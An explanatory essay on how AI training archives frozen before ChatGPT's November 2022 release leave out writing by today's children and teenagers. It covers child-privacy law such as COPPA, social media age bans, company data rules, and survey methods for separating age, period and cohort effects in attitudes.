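# Young people whose writing postdates pre-2022 training text

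## The 2022 cutoff and the birth years it leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models on existing human writing, much of it from the public web. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use to write, and AI systems have produced a growing share of new web text since. Some people who want AI to serve human values would therefore prefer to learn those values from older writing, which no chatbot can have influenced.

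Under that preference, training text includes almost nothing by today's children or by many of today's teenagers and young adults, who had hardly begun to write in public by the end of 2022. Whether this does any harm depends on who is missing, whether they think differently from the people who did write, and whether developers can learn their views some other way.

### Corpora, training and alignment targets

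A text corpus is a large collection of text that developers use to train a language model. They measure its size in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and predicts. Stasenko and Yamshchikov describe their Common Corpus as the largest open dataset of this kind, with about two trillion tokens that are all out of copyright or under open licences, covering many languages and a large amount of computer code.

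Pretraining is the first training stage. The model reads a stretch of the corpus and guesses the next token, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. After enough repetitions, the model's continuations resemble its corpus. This is easy to see in a small model that Hayk Grigorian, a student at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania, trained entirely on 90 gigabytes of London texts from 1800 to 1875. Given the opening "It was the year of our Lord 1834", the model wrote about streets full of protest and the policies of Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*. The output of this hobby project is often incoherent, but the model can't draw on anything later than 1875.

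The same article describes a proposal by the psychologist Michael Varnum and his collaborators to study the attitudes of past societies by questioning models of this sort. They concede that elites wrote most of what survives from earlier periods, so a model of those texts may be a poor guide to everyone else alive at the time. A corpus from any period leaves out people who wrote nothing.

Post-training is later training that uses instructions, human ratings or written principles to shape a model's behaviour. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a sample of the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers those people prefer. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues note in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that paid workers do most of this rating, but that companies with many users also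 ask those users to give a thumbs up or down, or to choose between two answers. They say that large datasets give a model its capabilities and human feedback teaches it what not to do. This slightly oversimplifies, because a model trained only on text from Victorian London will have picked up Victorian opinions before anybody rates an answer.

An alignment target is the set of values, preferences or principles that an AI system is meant to serve. People decide what it should contain using value data, which is text, ratings or survey answers from which they infer values. Suppose a developer wants a model's advice to fit what people think about whether a school may read its pupils' private messages. The developer could search an archive of old forum arguments, ask raters to compare answers this month, or commission a survey. The archive would contain posts by parents, teachers and former pupils,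 but very little from anyone who is a pupil now. A developer who uses frozen value data relies only on material like this archive, from before a fixed date, and never updates it.

### Why late 2022

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies the publicly accessible web about once a month. The researchers ran every page through a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI) and counted pages scoring 0.2 or above as written with AI. These made up 10 percent of pages in July 2026, compared with around 1 percent in 2021 and 2022. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) attributes much of the earlier figure to false positives, because the flagship detector from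 the same company flagged far fewer pages from those years.

The 10 percent figure understates the change in new writing, because any snapshot includes many old pages. Among pages in the July 2026 snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35 percent showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, so this figure may not hold for the rest. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which covers more than 5 million pages in several languages, reports a higher overall share of AI text, rising from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25 percent by August 2026. Language cannot explain the gap between this and the 10 percent figure, which covers only English pages, because the larger study found more AI text in English than in other languages. Differences in sampling and detection are likelier causes. The larger study corrects its estimates for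 AI text that detectors miss as well as for false alarms. Both studies found very little AI text on the web before 2022 and a great deal by 2026.

Any cutoff date is approximate, because a few people were already using language models to write before ChatGPT. Some careful projects stop earlier. wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use each word, only covers text through 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, its maintainer doubts that anyone has "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". From here on, "the cutoff" means 30 November 2022, the last date for which we can assume that text is free of widespread AI writing.

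Collectors of older text often compare it to steel made before 1945. Nuclear explosions since then have spread radioactive particles through the air, and newer steel carries traces of them, so makers of sensitive radiation detectors have looked for older steel. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) credits John Graham-Cumming, former chief technology officer of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, with applying the comparison to text. He keeps an online catalogue of sources from before the spread of AI writing, including an August 2022 copy of Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's public-domain books and a 2020 archive of program code. In June 2025 he wrote a blog post about the idea and shared it on the forum Hacker News, where one reader replied that such text can only become more valuable because nobody can make more of it. Another wanted it for research on how humans use words.

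ISBNdb, a book database company, now offers AI laboratories printed books from before 2022 in lots of 1,000 to a million, according to 404 Media reporting described in *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026). Libraries are another source of older text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) presents 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, totaling 242 billion tokens.

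The buyers mostly worry about model collapse, the decline that sets in when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Burden and colleagues give an example in which 1 percent of people wear red hats, 99 percent wear blue, and a model learns from a random sample of 20 people. The chance that all 20 wear blue is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 percent. A model trained only on blue hats writes only about blue hats. Its writing goes onto the web, the share of red hats in the next sample falls to perhaps 0.5 percent, and the chance of missing them rises to about 90 percent. After some rounds, red hats are gone. Rare things disappear first, and these can include the opinions of a small group.

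Graham-Cumming's catalogue, wordfreq and the book trade exist to protect the quality of models or of research on language, not to study values. Old text may also be useful as data about values, because people who have talked with chatbots for years may repeat the chatbots' opinions as their own values.

A rule that discards everything after November 2022 also discards human writing. If 35 percent of dated pages from after the cutoff show signs of AI authorship, about 65 percent do not. Keeping only the human-written pages would require finding the AI text, and Burden and colleagues consider current methods for finding and removing it not very effective. The two detectors that Pew Research Center compared agreed on 96 percent of pages, but most pages are human-written, and any two lenient detectors would agree on those. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals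 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. That is good enough for tracking a trend but poor for deciding whether a particular sixteen-year-old wrote a particular post. Anyone can alter the date stamp on a page, but a copy that an archive made in 2022 shows that the text existed by then.

### Who could have written before the cutoff

Age on 30 November 2022 sorts people into groups:

- People who were under 13 were born after 30 November 2009. In early December 2026 the oldest of them are 17.
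- People who were 13 to 17 were born between December 2004 and the end of November 2009. In early December 2026 they are 17 to 22.
- People who were 18 or over are now at least 22.

Thirteen is the dividing age because most large platforms refuse accounts to younger children, largely on account of COPPA, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. A person's years of possible public writing before the cutoff are then

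$$w = \max(0,\; C - b - 13)$$

where C is the cutoff in years, 2022.9, and b is the date of birth in years. The "max" keeps the answer at zero for people who had not yet turned 13.

| Born | b | C − b − 13 | w (years) | Age at the cutoff | Age in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| late 1992 | 1992.9 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 30 | 34 |
| late 2004 | 2004.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 18 | 22 |
| early 2008 | 2008.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 14 | 18 |
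| early 2010 | 2010.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

A voter who is 18 at the end of 2026 had less than two years, at ages 13 and 14, to add writing to the archive, while a 34-year-old had seventeen years, most of them as an adult.

The formula measures the opportunity to write, which is only a loose guide to how much anyone wrote. Many children under 13 give a false age and post anyway, so w = 0 means very little writing rather than none. The formula overstates opportunity for older people, since someone born in 1950 has w = 59.9 but the public web did not exist for about half of that time. It also ignores private writing. Burden and colleagues point out that e-mail and messaging services hold a lot of human text from before 2022 outside the public domain, and some of that must come from teenagers.

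The result also depends on the archive. With wordfreq's earlier date, C is 2022.0, the 18-year-old's 1.8 years shrink to 0.9, and everyone born after the start of 2009 has zero. For a library of public-domain books, the cutoff is so early that hardly anyone now alive has any years at all. A developer who drew value data only from old books would leave out a sixty-year-old as completely as a twelve-year-old. The complaint about young people in particular applies to archives of recent web text, which contain a lot of writing by their parents' generation but not by them.

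Nobody who was under 13 at the cutoff turns 18 before December 2027. Most opinion surveys interview only adults, so they don't yet include anyone from this group. A 2026 poll of "18 to 24-year-olds" covers people who had between about one and nine years of possible public writing before ChatGPT. Evidence about people who were under 13 at the cutoff has to come from surveys of teenagers.

### How large the missing group will become

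No one with w = 0 is an adult yet, but by a rough count their share of the adult population in the United States will grow quickly. Births there ran at about 4 million a year for most of the 2010s and fell to about 3.7 million by 2022. By the end of 2030, about three years' worth of the group will have turned 18, or some 12 million of roughly 280 million adults, a little over 4 percent. When the youngest members turn 18 in November 2040, the whole group will number about 50 million in an adult population of perhaps 290 million, or 17 percent, and will include every adult under 31.

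Adding the people who were 13 to 17 at the cutoff, about 21 million based on births, brings the 2040 share to roughly a quarter. On average, they had two and a half years in which they could have written something before the cutoff. The adult totals are rounded, and immigration will add to the young groups, but neither would change the shares much. Countries with younger populations than the United States will reach these shares sooner.

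An archive frozen in 2022 would look almost complete to a developer who checked it against the American electorate of 2026, but by 2040 it would lack writing by a sixth of the electorate.

### Teenagers wrote much of the old web

The pre-2022 web does contain a lot of writing by young people. Early model builders used links posted on Reddit, a discussion site, to choose web pages, and a 2016 Pew survey found that 64 percent of Reddit's adult users in the United States were between 18 and 29. The survey left out minors, who would make the site younger still. Blogs, fan fiction and gaming forums probably lean young too. One could even argue that such a corpus overrepresents the young and underrepresents the old.

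The young people in pre-2022 training text have grown up. The Reddit users who were 18 to 29 in 2016 are now about 28 to 40, and someone who argued on a forum at 15 in 2010 is 31. The text records what earlier teenagers thought, so it represents today's teenagers only to the extent that the two groups are alike. Even those who were 13 to 17 at the cutoff left less writing than one might expect, because they spent their time elsewhere. In Pew's 2022 survey of American teenagers, 14 percent used Reddit and 67 percent used the video app TikTok.

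The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether fifteen-year-olds think as they do mainly because of their age or because of when they grew up. A fifteen-year-old from 2010 is a decent stand-in for one from 2026 only if age is the main reason, in which case the archive already contains the missing point of view in the writing of earlier teenagers. Either way, earlier teenagers cannot stand in for today's on experiences that are new, such as attending a school where most of the class could have a chatbot write the essay.

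### The argument in four premises

The case that this absence matters runs as follows.

1. People who were children or young teenagers at the cutoff are missing, wholly or nearly so, from text written before it. The birth-year arithmetic supports this strongly for those who were under 13 and less strongly for those who were 13 to 17.
2. Their moral and political attitudes differ from those of the people who did write, and the differences will last. Attitudes that fade by the age of thirty would not be enough, since the archive holds plenty of writing by people who were once young.
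3. No other stage of training supplies what is missing. A developer might pretrain on old text and still collect ratings from twenty-year-olds, or survey them, and if that works the gap in the corpus does little damage.
4. Their claim to be counted outweighs the benefit of value data free of AI influence. Someone who accepts everything else could still reject this, on the ground that the views of people who grew up with chatbots are the very ones most likely to carry the chatbots' influence.

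If all four premises hold, developers should not build an alignment target from frozen value data alone. The argument needs all four. Someone who thinks young people will eventually adopt their parents' opinions can reject the second premise, and someone who trusts human ratings can reject the third.

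## What keeps young people's writing out of training data

Extending a training archive by four years, to the end of 2026, would take in the years when people born in early 2010 turned 13 and then 16. It would still lack much of their writing, for four reasons. Laws make it expensive to collect anything from a child. Companies have their own rules about minors' data. Teenagers mostly post in places that web crawlers can't read, or they post speech and video. And from late 2022 onwards, it is hard to tell whether a teenager or a chatbot wrote a given text.

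### How COPPA works

COPPA matters well beyond the United States because so many large platforms are American. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote the detailed rule that implements the law.

Section 6502 of the U.S. Code's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998* (2022) makes it unlawful for certain operators to collect personal information from a child in ways that break the FTC's rule. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the government's online copy of the regulation, defines a child as anyone under 13. An operator is a person or company that runs a website or online service for commercial purposes and collects or keeps personal information about its users. Nonprofits that fall outside the FTC's general powers are exempt.

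An operator has duties to children in two situations. In the first, the service is "directed to children", which the FTC judges from its subject matter, animated characters, music, the age of its models, its advertising and any good evidence about who uses it. In the second, the service is for a general audience, like most discussion forums, but the operator has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. The rule doesn't define actual knowledge, but the FTC's *COPPA* enforcement policy statement on age verification gives the example of an age check that identifies a user as 11. A forum that has never learned any user's age doesn't have actual knowledge.

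Some services appeal to children without having them as the main audience. They may ask every visitor's age and apply COPPA only to those who report being under 13, as long as the question doesn't encourage anyone to lie.

Personal information includes names, addresses, photographs, voice recordings and the cookie numbers or IP addresses that let a service recognise a returning user. It also includes information "concerning the child" that an operator collects from the child online and combines with an identifier. A child's opinion about school uniforms isn't listed by itself, but it could easily count if it appears in a signed post from a registered account.

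An operator must obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting, using or disclosing any of this. It has to tell a parent what it will collect and why, and make a reasonable effort to check that the person who agrees is the parent. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment, a call to trained staff and a check of the parent's identity document. Only operators that don't disclose the child's information may instead accept a parent's reply to an email or text message and follow up with a confirmation. Disclosure includes letting a child post identifiable information on a public message board or in a chat room.

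Public writing is one of the most expensive activities a company can offer children. A drawing app that keeps each child's pictures private can get parental consent by email. A story-sharing site where children post under their own names must use a stricter consent method or remove nearly all personal information from each post before publishing it. Companies can avoid this cost by refusing accounts to younger children.

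COPPA regulates online services that collect personal information from children, so neither a child nor a parent breaks it by posting. A nonprofit library can usually run an online poetry contest for ten-year-olds without having to comply with COPPA. If few children under 13 write on the public web, that is partly because companies have decided that hosting them isn't worth the trouble.

### The 2025 amendments and the 2026 statement on age checks

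The FTC published a revised rule on 22 April 2025. It took effect on 23 June 2025, and operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amendments. In a change that bears directly on AI, operators must now obtain separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Previously, they had to let parents consent to the collection of the information without also consenting to its disclosure.

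The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires companies to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service, meaning the company can't provide the service without it. Disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. A story-sharing site therefore can't rely on parents' general consent to sell children's identifiable stories to an AI laboratory. It must ask about the sale separately, and it can't exclude a child whose parent refuses.

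The FTC mentions AI in its explanation of the amendments, but the rule itself uses only the general word "integral". The remark about AI concerns disclosure to other companies. An operator that trains its own model on children's posts must tell parents how it plans to use the information and then get ordinary parental consent.

Many services check age only by asking for a date of birth. The FTC's policy statement on age checks cites the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which calls this method "very easy to circumvent". A better check may need a face scan or an identity document, but scanning an eleven-year-old's face without a parent's consent could itself break COPPA. According to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026), the agency announced on 25 February 2026 that it would not take action over information that services collect only to determine age. The services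 must delete the information promptly, keep it secure and use a reasonably accurate method. The statement leaves the COPPA rule unchanged, though the FTC plans to review it.

This will probably reduce the amount of writing by children under 13 on general-audience sites, because services that check ages properly will find more of these children. It won't help researchers identify posts by fifteen-year-olds, because a service that wants to stay within the FTC's promise may use age information only to check ages, not to sort posts by the writer's age.

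Congress may also raise the age. The Future of Privacy Forum's *COPPA 2.0 redline Senate vs. House* (2026), which compares two bills with the current statute, shows a proposal to define a child as someone under 14. That change wouldn't affect text from before the cutoff, but it could remove a year of each person's early writing from any later archive.

### Age limits elsewhere

Article 8 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their personal data. The default is 16, but member states may lower it to 13. Below that age, a parent must consent. The article applies only when a service relies on consent as its legal basis. Developers who copy public web pages have generally relied instead on "legitimate interests", which means weighing their purposes against the rights of the people whose data they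 take. Under Article 6, this weighing needs particular care when the person is a child. Article 8 alone therefore doesn't stop a developer from copying a fourteen-year-old's public blog, though a regulator could decide that the child's interests outweigh the developer's.

Newer laws restrict who may have a social media account. Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, counted seven countries with bans in force by October 2026 and more than 60 formally exploring restrictions. Counts differ because reporters disagree about which bans are in force. VietnamPlus' *Nhiều nước đặt giới hạn tuổi sử dụng mạng xã hội* lists Malaysia among the countries already applying a limit, but Perrino reports that Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to comply. Perrino's account is more detailed and probably right.

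Rules on children's social media use vary widely by country. Brazil links under-16s' accounts to their parents' accounts, according to an AFP tally in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Turkey closes the accounts of children under 15 and requires private accounts for those aged 15 to 17, according to Takvim's *Türkiye'den sonra Polonya da sıraya girdi!* (2026). Several more limits are coming. Andorra's parliament passed one on 26 November, as Biometric Update's *Andorra sets 16 years as minimum age* (2026) reports, and Reuters' *Italy set to introduce social media curbs for teenagers* describes another in Italy.

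| Place | Rule | Status at the end of November 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | No accounts under 16 | In force since December 2025 | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Brazil | Accounts under 16 linked to a parent's | Law introduced in March 2026 | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Indonesia | Restrictions under 16 | In force | VietnamPlus |
| United Arab Emirates | Limit at 15 | In force | VietnamPlus |
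| Turkey | No accounts under 15, private accounts at 15 to 17 | In force since 1 November 2026 | Takvim |
| Malaysia | No accounts under 16 | Postponed to January 2027 | Perrino |
| Andorra | Minimum age of 16 on selected networks | Passed | Biometric Update |
| United Kingdom | No social media under 16 | Planned for 2027 | VietnamPlus |
| Italy | No accounts under 13, linked accounts at 13 to 15 | Before parliament | Reuters |
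| Poland | No accounts under 15 | Draft, with a start date of 1 September 2027 | Takvim |

The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, which Главком's *Діти і соцмережі* dates to 17 September 2026, would set common rules for all EU countries. Children under 13 could not have social media accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could spend at most an hour a day on a limited account that a parent opens and manages. In the United States, 16 states were advancing limits on minors' access to social media at the start of 2026, according to Mondaq's *Little Users, Big Rules* (2026).

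All these laws are too recent to have affected text from before the cutoff, but they matter to a developer who hopes to fill the gap with newer writing. The formula in the previous section counts years of possible public writing from age 13. In a country with an effective limit of 16, the count would start three years later.

Few limits are fully effective, however. Perrino reports that more than 80 percent of Australian under-16s kept using social media accounts in the first months of the ban. 정 and 신 (2026), in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, a report for the Korean broadcaster SBS, give separate figures for use and accounts from the Australian government's survey of children aged 10 to 15. The share who used social media fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, while the share who had an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Children can often watch videos without an account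 but usually need one to post or comment, so the ban may have reduced their writing more than the headline figure suggests.

Those who kept accounts often used a false age. Luke Wolfenden of the University of Newcastle in Australia, whose team followed 408 adolescents, told SBS that only 66 percent had faced an age check. The most common check was typing in an age.

### Company rules

Large platforms generally keep their minimum age of 13 even in countries where COPPA doesn't apply. AI developers have additional rules, which differ for chatbot conversations and public posts.

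For conversations, the three best-known chatbot companies took different positions in their 2025 policies:

- Anthropic allowed only adults to use Claude, its chatbot. Any minors' conversations in its training data would come from users who had lied about their age.
- OpenAI allowed ChatGPT users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission. It could train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out, and from September 2025 a parent with a linked account could switch off training on a teenager's conversations.
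- Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 through accounts that parents manage, and told parents that it would not train its AI on those children's data.

A sixteen-year-old's conversations could therefore have reached OpenAI's training data, while Anthropic's rules would have kept them out.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, matters most for public posts because it trains models on its own users' writing. The company has told users that it trains on adults' public posts but not on posts from under-18s' accounts. In September 2024 Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, confirmed to an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had used adults' public posts going back to 2007. She could not answer a senator's question about people who opened their accounts as minors and are now adults.

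Whether minors' posts are excluded temporarily or permanently depends on which age a company checks. If it checks the user's present age, everything a woman posted at 15 becomes available when she turns 18, so the gap slowly fills with a delay of up to five years. If it checks her age when she wrote each post, what she wrote before 18 stays out for good.

These promises also cover only places where a company knows who its users are. An ordinary web crawl doesn't record writers' ages, so a developer that excludes minors' data from its own platform can still train on a fifteen-year-old's fan fiction from another site.

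### Closed and spoken media

Teenagers who post in public mostly use services that produce little text. In Pew Research Center's survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2024, 90 percent used YouTube, 63 percent TikTok, 61 percent Instagram and 55 percent Snapchat. Only 17 percent used X and 14 percent Reddit, the two services on the list where people mainly write for strangers. Pew asked about use rather than posting, and many users only read or watch, so the share who write on Reddit must be below 14 percent.

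Developers can collect speech more easily than private writing. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video to help train GPT-4. A developer could do the same with videos in which teenagers talk about politics or school. The transcripts would include the confident minority who speak to a camera but miss the much larger number who only like or share clips.

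Common Crawl and similar collections don't include private text such as group chats, Snapchat messages and conversations on invitation-only servers on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Some of the new age laws may push more conversation into these places. Poland's draft exempts messaging apps, according to Takvim, so a fourteen-year-old could still move an argument from Instagram comments to a group chat. Turkey's private accounts for 15- to 17-year-olds hide posts from public view even when the law allows them.

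A habit of writing in private can continue after age limits stop applying. Someone who has talked with friends in closed groups since age 12 has little reason to start a public blog at 18.

### Who wrote it

Some writing by young people since 2022 is public, such as student newspapers, essays on school websites, posts on study forums and entries in writing competitions, but it is hard to know how much of it they wrote themselves. Pew found that 13 percent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26 percent in 2024. In autumn 2025 Pew asked about chatbots in general, and 54 percent had used one for help with schoolwork. About one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Because the question changed, the 54 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier two, but the change couldn't plausibly account for the whole increase.

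"Help" can mean that a student once asked a chatbot to explain photosynthesis, or that the student reworded an argument the chatbot wrote about the death penalty. In the second case the wording is the student's, but the opinions, which are what matter for value data, are partly the chatbot's. A detector that looks at wording can't separate the two contributions.

Simple arithmetic shows why the level of use matters even with a good detector. Let p be the share of essays that a chatbot substantially wrote, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest essays that it wrongly flags. After a developer discards everything flagged, the share of chatbot essays among those that remain is

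$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of chatbot-written essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of student-written ones. If chatbots wrote one essay in ten, they wrote about 1 percent of the essays left after the flagged ones are removed. If they wrote half, the figure is nearly 10 percent, even though the detector is the same. Both shares are hypothetical, because Pew's figures are for teenagers rather than essays, but the true share for school essays is rising.

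This doubt does not extend to everything that teenagers write. Someone who uses a chatbot for a history essay probably doesn't use one to complain about the bus in a comment thread. The doubt is greatest for long, formal, argued text, which is also where a developer would look for reasoned moral and political views.

### Three hard cases

A 12-year-old joining a general-audience gaming forum might enter a birth year that makes her 15. The forum then has no actual knowledge that she is a child, so COPPA doesn't require it to get her parents' consent before her posts go online. If a crawler copies those posts into a training corpus, the corpus includes her writing, but the only age on record for her is wrong, so a developer couldn't use it to learn what 12-year-olds think. If a moderator later learns her real age, the forum must get her parents' consent or stop collecting from her. Her parents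 can also have the forum delete what it holds, but that right doesn't cover copies other people have already made. On a site aimed mainly at children, her false age would have made no difference, because the operator must treat every user as a child.

The second case is a school essay that a teacher posts on the school's website. COPPA hardly applies, because a school is usually not a commercial operator and the rule covers information collected online from a child, whereas the website received the essay from the teacher. Laws on pupils' records may still require the school to remove the child's name or ask the parents first. If the pupil had typed the same essay into a commercial learning app, COPPA would apply to the company. In 2024 the FTC proposed adding an exception to the rule that would let schools authorise such collection. It left the exception out of the 2025 amendments to avoid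 conflict with the Education Department's plans for pupil records, and continues to follow its earlier guidance on this.

It is easy to establish that a pupil wrote the essay on the teacher's page if an archive copied the page in 2019, but authorship is doubtful if the page appeared in 2025. Either way, the essay is weak evidence of the pupil's values, because pupils write essays to get marks and may argue for a position the teacher assigned.

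A 16-year-old who spends his evenings arguing about politics on a private Discord server is too old for COPPA, old enough to consent for himself under Article 8 of the GDPR in every EU country, and old enough for an account even in Australia. No law in this section stops him from writing, and he may write more about politics in a month than most adults do in a year. But a crawler can't enter the server without an invitation, so none of his writing there ends up in the web crawls that developers use.

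### Protection and its cost to representation

The FTC describes COPPA's purpose as protecting children's privacy and giving parents control over who collects their children's information. These aims justify keeping much of children's writing away from AI developers. A model can memorise and repeat parts of its training text, and an adult may be dismayed to find that something she wrote at eleven, including her name and school, has been circulating for twenty years. Children are also poor judges of such risks, so the law requires their parents' consent.

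Legislators decided that companies should not harvest children's words, so the lack of children's identifiable data in the corpus is an intended result of the law. The lack of their opinions is a side effect. COPPA leaves room for anonymous posts, nonprofit projects and collection with parental consent, and neither its definitions nor its consent procedure addresses whether twelve-year-olds' views should influence an AI system. A developer could include more of those views through consented surveys or other collection methods without weakening the protection.

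How much of young people's writing is lost as a side effect depends on how a government chooses to protect children. A ban on accounts removes the writing along with the risk. Design rules, such as limits on endless scrolling or on messages from strangers, let a fourteen-year-old keep posting in public, unless they make young people's accounts private. Perrino finds that governments generally prefer design rules to complete bans, and that Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or oppose a full ban. According to VietnamPlus, France's Constitutional Council rejected a bill to ban under-15s from social media over concern that it restricted children's basic rights too much.

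Privacy law also conflicts with keeping a permanent archive. Under the COPPA rule, an operator may keep a child's personal information only as long as it needs it for the purpose of collection, and never indefinitely. A company that gathered signed essays from eleven-year-olds in 2026, even with every parent's consent, could not store them permanently as a record of what children believed that year. To keep them, it would have to remove the names and other identifiers, and then nobody could later ask the writers whether they still agreed.

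## How to tell a lasting generational difference from youth or passing events

The argument for counting the missing young people holds only if their attitudes differ lastingly from those of people who wrote before the cutoff, and one poll can't show that. Suppose 70 percent of twenty-year-olds and 50 percent of thirty-four-year-olds agree that a school should never read its pupils' private messages. The twenty-year-olds may move towards the older group's view once they have children at school, or they may keep their opinion for life.

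### Three effects, two measurements

Researchers distinguish three sources of such differences:

- An age effect comes from how old people are and fades as they grow older. A teenager who resents school rules usually stops caring about them after leaving school.
- A period effect is a change that events bring about in people of all ages at about the same time. Pew Research Center gives the example of Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency, which lowered trust in government in every age group.
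- A cohort effect is tied to when people were born and grew up, and they carry it through life. Lifelong thrift among people raised in the Great Depression would be one.

A survey records the year and each person's age. Birth year adds no new information because it equals the survey year minus age. In the lecture slides *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Duke sociologist Vaisey (2023) describes this as estimating three effects (age, survey year, and birth year) from two real variables.

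The algebra is short. Let A be age, P the survey year and C the birth year, and suppose that support for some view depends on all three in straight lines:

$$y = aA + pP + cC$$

Since C = P − A, the sum A − P + C is always zero, and adding any multiple k of it changes nothing:

$$y = (a+k)A + (p-k)P + (c+k)C$$

Every value of k fits the data equally well. One value removes the age effect and another removes the cohort effect. A larger sample doesn't help, because the two formulas give the same answer for every person in it. This ambiguity applies only to steady trends. If trust in government drops at every age in a single year, no smooth trend by age or birth year can reproduce the drop.

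The invented figures below apply this to the question about pupils' messages. The 2012 and 2026 columns are the data, and the 2040 columns are forecasts based on two explanations of that data.

| Age | 2012 | 2026 | 2040 if only birth year matters | 2040 if youth and events matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50% | 70% | unknown | 70% |
| 34 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

Under the cohort explanation, people don't change their minds. Support stays at 30 percent among people born in 1978, 50 percent among those born in 1992 and 70 percent among those born in 2006. The last group will still be at 70 percent in 2040, when they are 34. This explanation gives no basis for predicting support among people who will be 20 in 2040, because they were born in 2020.

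In the age story, birth year has no influence. People lose 20 points of support between the ages of 20 and 34, and some event between 2012 and 2026, perhaps a scandal about school surveillance, raised support by 20 points at every age. People born in 1992 stayed at 50 percent only because the two effects cancelled out. If nothing similar happens again, people born in 2006 will fall to 50 percent by 2040.

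An archive frozen at the end of 2022 contains plenty of writing by people born in 1992, who were 30 by then. If the difference is due to age, people born in 2006 will come to agree with them, so the archive misses little. If it is a cohort difference, no large group of writers in the archive ever supported the view at a rate of 70 percent.

Waiting until 2040 might not settle the question either. If events keep raising support by 20 points every fourteen years, the age explanation also predicts 70 percent support among 34-year-olds in 2040.

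Any estimate from repeated surveys of different people must therefore add an assumption. One option is to assume only a limit, for example that ageing doesn't increase support, and report the range of estimates that fit it. Ohjae Gowen, Ethan Fosse and Christopher Winship applied a bounding approach to the gender wage gap in a 2023 article in *Sociological Science*. Sometimes the pattern is so lopsided that most reasonable assumptions lead to the same conclusion. In 1972 over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the long-running General Social Survey (GSS) dropped the question. Vaisey's slides attribute about 85 percent of that change to cohort replacement, meaning that older people died and younger ones with different views reached adulthood.

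### Do adults change their minds?

A panel survey offers better evidence because it interviews the same people several times, which shows whether individuals change. For example, it might ask a woman every two years whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who doesn't work. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses this kind of survey to compare two models of how people hold opinions.

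In the active updating model, her answer at each interview is her previous answer plus whatever has moved her since:

$$y_{t} = y_{t-1} + v_{t}$$

If a new colleague with small children changes her mind in 2010, she starts from the changed opinion in 2012. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency U, formed before the study began, and each answer is that tendency plus a temporary disturbance:

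$$y_{t} = U + v_{t}$$

The colleague may still affect her answer in 2010, but by 2012 she has returned to her earlier answer. Settled people can give different answers from one interview to the next, but the changes don't last.

The models differ in what best predicts a third answer. If people update, the answer from 2010 is a better guide to 2012 than the answer from 2008, because it already includes everything that happened in between. If people return to a fixed tendency, both earlier answers are equally good. Kiley and Vaisey estimated

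$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \varphi\beta y_2 + (1-\varphi)\beta y_1$$

where β measures how predictable the third answer is at all, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. Settled dispositions give φ = 0.5. Active updating pushes φ towards 1.

They tested 183 questions from three GSS panels between 2006 and 2014, each of which interviewed a sample of adults three times over four years. One question asks whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again the third time, but 147 did. The evidence for lasting change is the surplus of 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample. This question has a higher φ (0.62)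 than three quarters of the others.

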